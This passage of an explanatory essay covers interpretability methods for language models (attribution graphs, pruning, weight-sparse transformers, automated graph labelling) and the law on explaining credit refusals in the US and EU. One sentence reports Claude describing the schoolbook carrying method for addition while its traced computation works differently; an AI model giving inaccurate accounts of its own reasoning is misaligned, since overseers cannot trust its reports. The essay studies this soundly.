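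For a smaller research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activity. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

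The graph has a node for each word fragment in the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely output. The strength of a link from node s to node t is

link from s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The links into a feature add up exactly to the input that determines how active it is, so every feature has its own list with additive completeness. But the totals are exact only because they include error terms, which nobody can interpret. The bank's list would be similar if its forty scores summed to 19 only because one row, labelled "unexplained", made up the difference.

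The researchers then prune the graph. A program ignores the signs of the links, rescales the links into each node so that they sum to 1, and adds up the strength of every path through the graph:

influence = A + A² + A³ + …

If A is the table of rescaled links, A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three steps, and so on. By default, the program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then prunes the links among them. The program ignores signs, so a feature can stay in the graph even if its positive and negative effects cancel out.

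Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the links, and that the pruned graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. The table shows the trade-off for one short prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and words that are still in the graph.

| Share of influence to keep | Nodes | Completeness score |
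|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruned graphs for other prompts often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so researchers do the last step by hand. They look at texts that activate each feature, label it, and merge features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. For the acronym "DAG", for instance, three features that respond to different forms of the word "digital" can be merged because only the word's first letter matters.

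Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams explain, so the 20% figure covers only the automatic pruning. The diagrams often leave out features that are necessary but "boring", such as those that detect that a prompt is about mathematics. Nobody has measured how much is lost when a researcher turns the pruned graph into a diagram with a few boxes, the version most people read.

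### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used the Dallas sentence to test whether Haiku works out the state first or has memorised the answer. In their diagram, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate others that promote saying the name of a capital. These two paths meet at features that promote saying "Austin". The diagram also shows a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

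The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing the activity of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found by tracing the Oakland version of the sentence, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

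This is much stronger evidence than a list of scores, because the diagram led to correct predictions about what would happen after a change. But the diagram is a short explanation that the researchers selected from a much longer one. Someone who wanted to know how much the shortcut contributed, for example, would have to go back to the graph.

A graph can also show that a model's own explanation is wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the total while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

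The addition graph did not allow equally precise predictions. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is based on the researchers' judgement of their own understanding, and such judgements have proved unreliable in other studies of explanations. The examples they published are success cases, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

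Attribution graphs are slow to read. Anthropic says it takes a few hours of human effort to understand a circuit, even for a prompt of tens of words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) puts the time to label one graph fully at one to two hours.

Some graphs don't fully explain an answer, however long someone studies them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because of features that respond to the text after "(B)", but not how it determined that B was correct. Much of that computation happens in the attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. Another prompt used scrambled letters to request malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

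The graphs also normally include only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that make it say it can't answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why it invented a fact about someone, a researcher needs to know why those features were inactive. They can compare the graph with one for a similar prompt about an unknown person, which is another case where the right comparison is more useful than a longer list.

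Readers can mislabel the features too. Ameisen and colleagues first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They discovered the mistake because they could test every pair of two-digit numbers. They expect these errors to be more common with vaguer concepts, such as harmful requests, which can't be checked this way.

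Their tests of the links were moderately encouraging. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. However, the replacement model's responses to such changes drifted further from the original model's with each layer. The test method also almost guarantees that direct links will appear correct, so effects several steps away, especially on the model's answer, are better evidence.

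### Models with fewer connections

Another way to get a shorter list is to train a model that needs fewer components. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

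One circuit determines whether a language model closes quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has only 12 nodes and 9 links. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the output. The researchers' diagram shows the whole circuit, so in this case a complete list is also short enough to read.

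Gao and colleagues also showed that they could use a circuit to predict a mistake. One of their models determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over all the text so far. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Wang and colleagues had made a similar prediction about GPT-2 small. When they added a sentence that repeated "Mary", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

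Gao and colleagues still spent about a day understanding each of the three short circuits they studied closely, which they had chosen because they looked simple. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones, and expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if the method scales well.

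Later work has extended the idea. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could interpret many of the remaining individual weights, far more than in ordinary models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead makes the attention connections in an already trained model sparser, aiming to simplify its circuits without making it less capable.

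Explaining an ordinary model's answer may not always require a long list of causes either. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a model can reproduce its most likely next words. A person may still not be able to understand that part. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most detailed studies of circuits have used small models or narrow tasks.

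### Language models that read the graphs

In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs, which allowed other researchers to produce far more graphs than anyone had time to read. Several teams have since automated the grouping and labelling of features in these graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) assigns features to groups by fixed rules, so a researcher can check why each feature is in its group.

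Patel and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 mini, describe each feature and sort the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. They tested the program on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. It found a supernode for the middle step in 97. Suppressing those supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

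They also compared the program's groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. Another language model, acting as judge, read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 81% with the program's groups of the most similar size. This test may favour the program, because the program and the judge both worked from written descriptions of the features, while people also use the links in the graph. When the judge had to identify texts that activated the group, it scored about 82% for both.

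*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by which words in the prompt activate them and which outputs they promote. One language model labels each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from the label. For eight groups in graphs about state capitals, human and automatic labels were about equally useful for predicting which words activated a group (average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77). The automatic labels were better for predicting a group's effect on the output (0.81, compared with 0.65 for human labels).

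Automation can also help people decide which graphs to read. Patel and colleagues made graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a language model choose the ten most interesting. The researchers thought two of the ten were worth reporting. In one, the model continued a passage about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although there was no mention of water in the passage, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river. On arithmetic, however, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure that researchers had found by hand.

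### The missing test of readers

No controlled study appears to have tested whether people understand a language model better after reading an attribution graph. The comparisons of human and automatic labels used language models as judges, so they share the weakness of other studies that use stand-ins for people. The researchers who made the successful predictions about brackets and names had found the circuits themselves, often after days of work, and no comparison group tried to predict the same mistakes without a circuit.

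Researchers could run such a test by giving some people the pruned graph, others the simplified diagram, and a third group only the prompt and the answer. Everyone would then predict how the model would respond if researchers changed the prompt or suppressed particular features. The test would have to include prompts for which the graph gives no useful insight, since Lindsey and colleagues' estimate implies that these are about three-quarters of the total.

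## What the law requires people to be told

Molnar says that companies need complete causal attributions when the law requires them to specify every feature that influenced a decision. The main American and European rules on credit decisions require lenders to give applicants true and specific reasons, but not to list every such feature. Authorities in both places have warned against explanations that are too long or too complicated. Regulators can demand much more, including access to the system.

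### Refusal letters in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but warns that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It gives no evidence for that figure.

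Each of the four reasons a lender gives must be a factor that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter has to include it, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. The bank would also break the rule by hiding a postcode that was a principal reason for the refusal. But the CFPB doesn't define how large a factor's share must be to count as "principal", so the bank could probably leave out a postcode that ranked tenth.

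The reasons can also be very short. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess that "length of residence" means too short, but "number of accounts" would be harder to interpret, because an applicant might have too many or too few.

If the bank's model can't settle a case and a loan officer refuses the applicant after reviewing the file, the reasons have to come from both stages, though the CFPB advises against giving more than four reasons in total. If the bank refused the applicant only because it had lowered its limit from 35% to 20%, the bank's letter would not include this, because the reasons must relate to factors that the system scored.

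The same letter may include a second list. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's model, so they don't replace the reasons for the refusal. An applicant could receive eight or nine items explaining two different outputs, and might easily read them as one list.

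### Turning scores into reasons

Lenders need a rule for picking a few reasons from many scores, and the CFPB describes two that it accepts. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and pick the factors where the applicant falls furthest below it. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants who only just passed. The reasons in an applicant's letter can therefore depend on which average the lender uses.

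Suppose each feature affects the bank's risk estimate separately, and the applicants the bank only just approved had an average estimated risk of 19%. Suppose most of them also had nearly full credit cards. The table shows how many percentage points each factor adds to the refused applicant's risk under each comparison.

| Factor | Compared with all applicants (12%) | Compared with those just approved (19%) |
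|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 7 | 1 |
| New accounts | 5 | 5 |
| Size of the loan | 4 | 4 |
| Recent move | 3 | 3 |
| Short time in current job | 2 | 2 |
| Steady income | −2 | −3 |
| Other 34 features combined | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 12 |

With the first comparison, the four reasons are card balances, new accounts, the size of the loan and the recent move. With the second, the short time in the job replaces card balances. Both letters would be based on a method that the CFPB accepts. Yet if the applicant paid the cards down to the average level and closed the new accounts, the estimate would fall by 12 points to 19%, low enough for approval. Someone who received the second letter wouldn't know that paying down the cards would help.

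The way the bank records its data also affects which reasons make the list. If it split card balances into four features that added 1.75 points each, none of them would make the top four in either column. The CFPB's commentary has no rule about when a lender should combine related features into one reason.

Both of the CFPB's methods also require each factor to have its own score, as it does in a traditional scorecard that adds up points. When factors work together, an attribution method has to supply the scores, and different methods often give different scores. For example, the applicant's two missed payments add 4 points together, and either one alone would also add 4. The applicant's high balances and new accounts add 8 points together, but neither adds any alone. The table shows three ways of scoring the factors behind these 12 points.

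| Method | Each missed payment | High balances | New accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one factor from the full set | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Add one factor to the baseline | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 4 | 4 |

A letter giving two reasons would name the balances and new accounts under the first and third methods, and the two missed payments under the second. The CFPB allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method it describes. That test is hard to apply here because the CFPB doesn't specify in either method how to score a factor when the effects can't be separated.

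In *Regulation B*, the compliance firm Bankers Compliance tells lenders to disclose all the reasons for a refusal so that applicants know what they would need to fix to qualify in future, though it notes that lenders may stop at four. "All the reasons" probably means every problem that a loan officer would recognise, not all forty scores. A lender would also have to check which changes would reverse the decision, because these can't always be identified from the largest shortfalls, as the card balances show.

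### The withdrawn circulars on algorithms

The CFPB twice issued guidance on how these duties apply to modern credit models. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that they had to meet the notice requirements even if they used complex algorithms such as machine learning, according to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the CFPB's sample forms for refusal letters.

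Neither circular is in effect. The CFPB withdrew the first on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the withdrawn documents. In its notice, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" (Venable, *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025). The National Consumer Law Center (2025) has published advice on how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits.

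The duty still applies after the agency withdrew its guidance, because Regulation B and its commentary remain in force. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* shows amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026. The requirement to describe the factors actually scored has no exception for complicated models, so a bank that uses a neural network still has to find out which factors led to a refusal.

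### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading judgment on what this right means for credit is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk.

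After a phone company turned a woman down because of a bad credit assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested, however, that her credit standing was very good. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to tell her more. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the explanation was inadequate, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough.

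CK went to a court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert called for a nearly complete list, including all the personal data used to build the factors, the value she received for each factor, the ranges of data that would have earned the same value, and the mathematical formula. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

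The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much explanation the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice took this to be asking whether CK could demand an "exhaustive explanation", but its answer does not use the word "exhaustive". In February 2025, it ruled that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But a company can't avoid explaining a decision because its system is complicated.

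The Court did require one kind of completeness, because the explanation has to let people understand which of their personal data the company used. A separate part of the GDPR lets them check that the data are correct. An applicant in the EU may therefore be able to learn all forty facts the bank's model used, but the judgment does not require the bank to attach a score to each one.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different data about her would have changed the result, though it left that decision to the Vienna court. For the refused applicant, the bank could say that the estimate would have been 19% with average card balances and no new accounts. The bank can check this statement by running the model once, but it could still mislead people about which factors mattered most in the original decision.

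The best argument for the expert's longer list is that it would help people catch a false explanation. CK had reason to be suspicious because the information she received contradicted the refusal, but a false explanation that fitted the decision would have been much harder to detect. A list of forty scores wouldn't be enough, because a company could invent scores that add up, so the expert also asked for the formula and other people's results.

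The Court ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right that CK relied on covers decisions made solely by automated means. A newer right, in *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, can also apply when a person makes the final decision using an AI system's output. Someone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the "main elements of the decision". "Main elements" is closer to Regulation B's principal reasons than to a list of every factor.

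The right in Article 86 covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III to the Act. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, these include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR.

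Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules for the uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only rules in the first three sections of Chapter III, so it does not affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date did not change.

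A bank could still raise two objections to a request made now. First, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so the bank could argue that its model won't officially be high-risk until December 2027. Second, the amended Act exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before Chapter III applies, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could exempt a bank from Article 86 for as long as it keeps its credit model largely unchanged. The GDPR right has no such gap, though White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

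### What regulators can inspect

Data protection authorities can see far more than applicants. The Court of Justice of the European Union cites a GDPR provision that lets the authorities obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their work. Their staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so a company can't withhold a formula from them just because it wants to keep it from customers or competitors.

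The AI Act, as amended, also lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, obtain documents that companies keep under the Act. These bodies must request the documents through the authority that supervises the market. The European Commission's AI Office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, and can appoint outside auditors. However, the AI Office directly supervises only certain systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so national authorities would normally supervise a bank's credit model.

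None of these powers depends on the bank having computed forty scores. An auditor checking whether postcodes affect refusals could learn more from running the model on the same applicants with different postcodes than from reading the scores. This would also show whether the effect depends on the applicants' other circumstances. A full list for each applicant might help the auditor decide which cases to test first.
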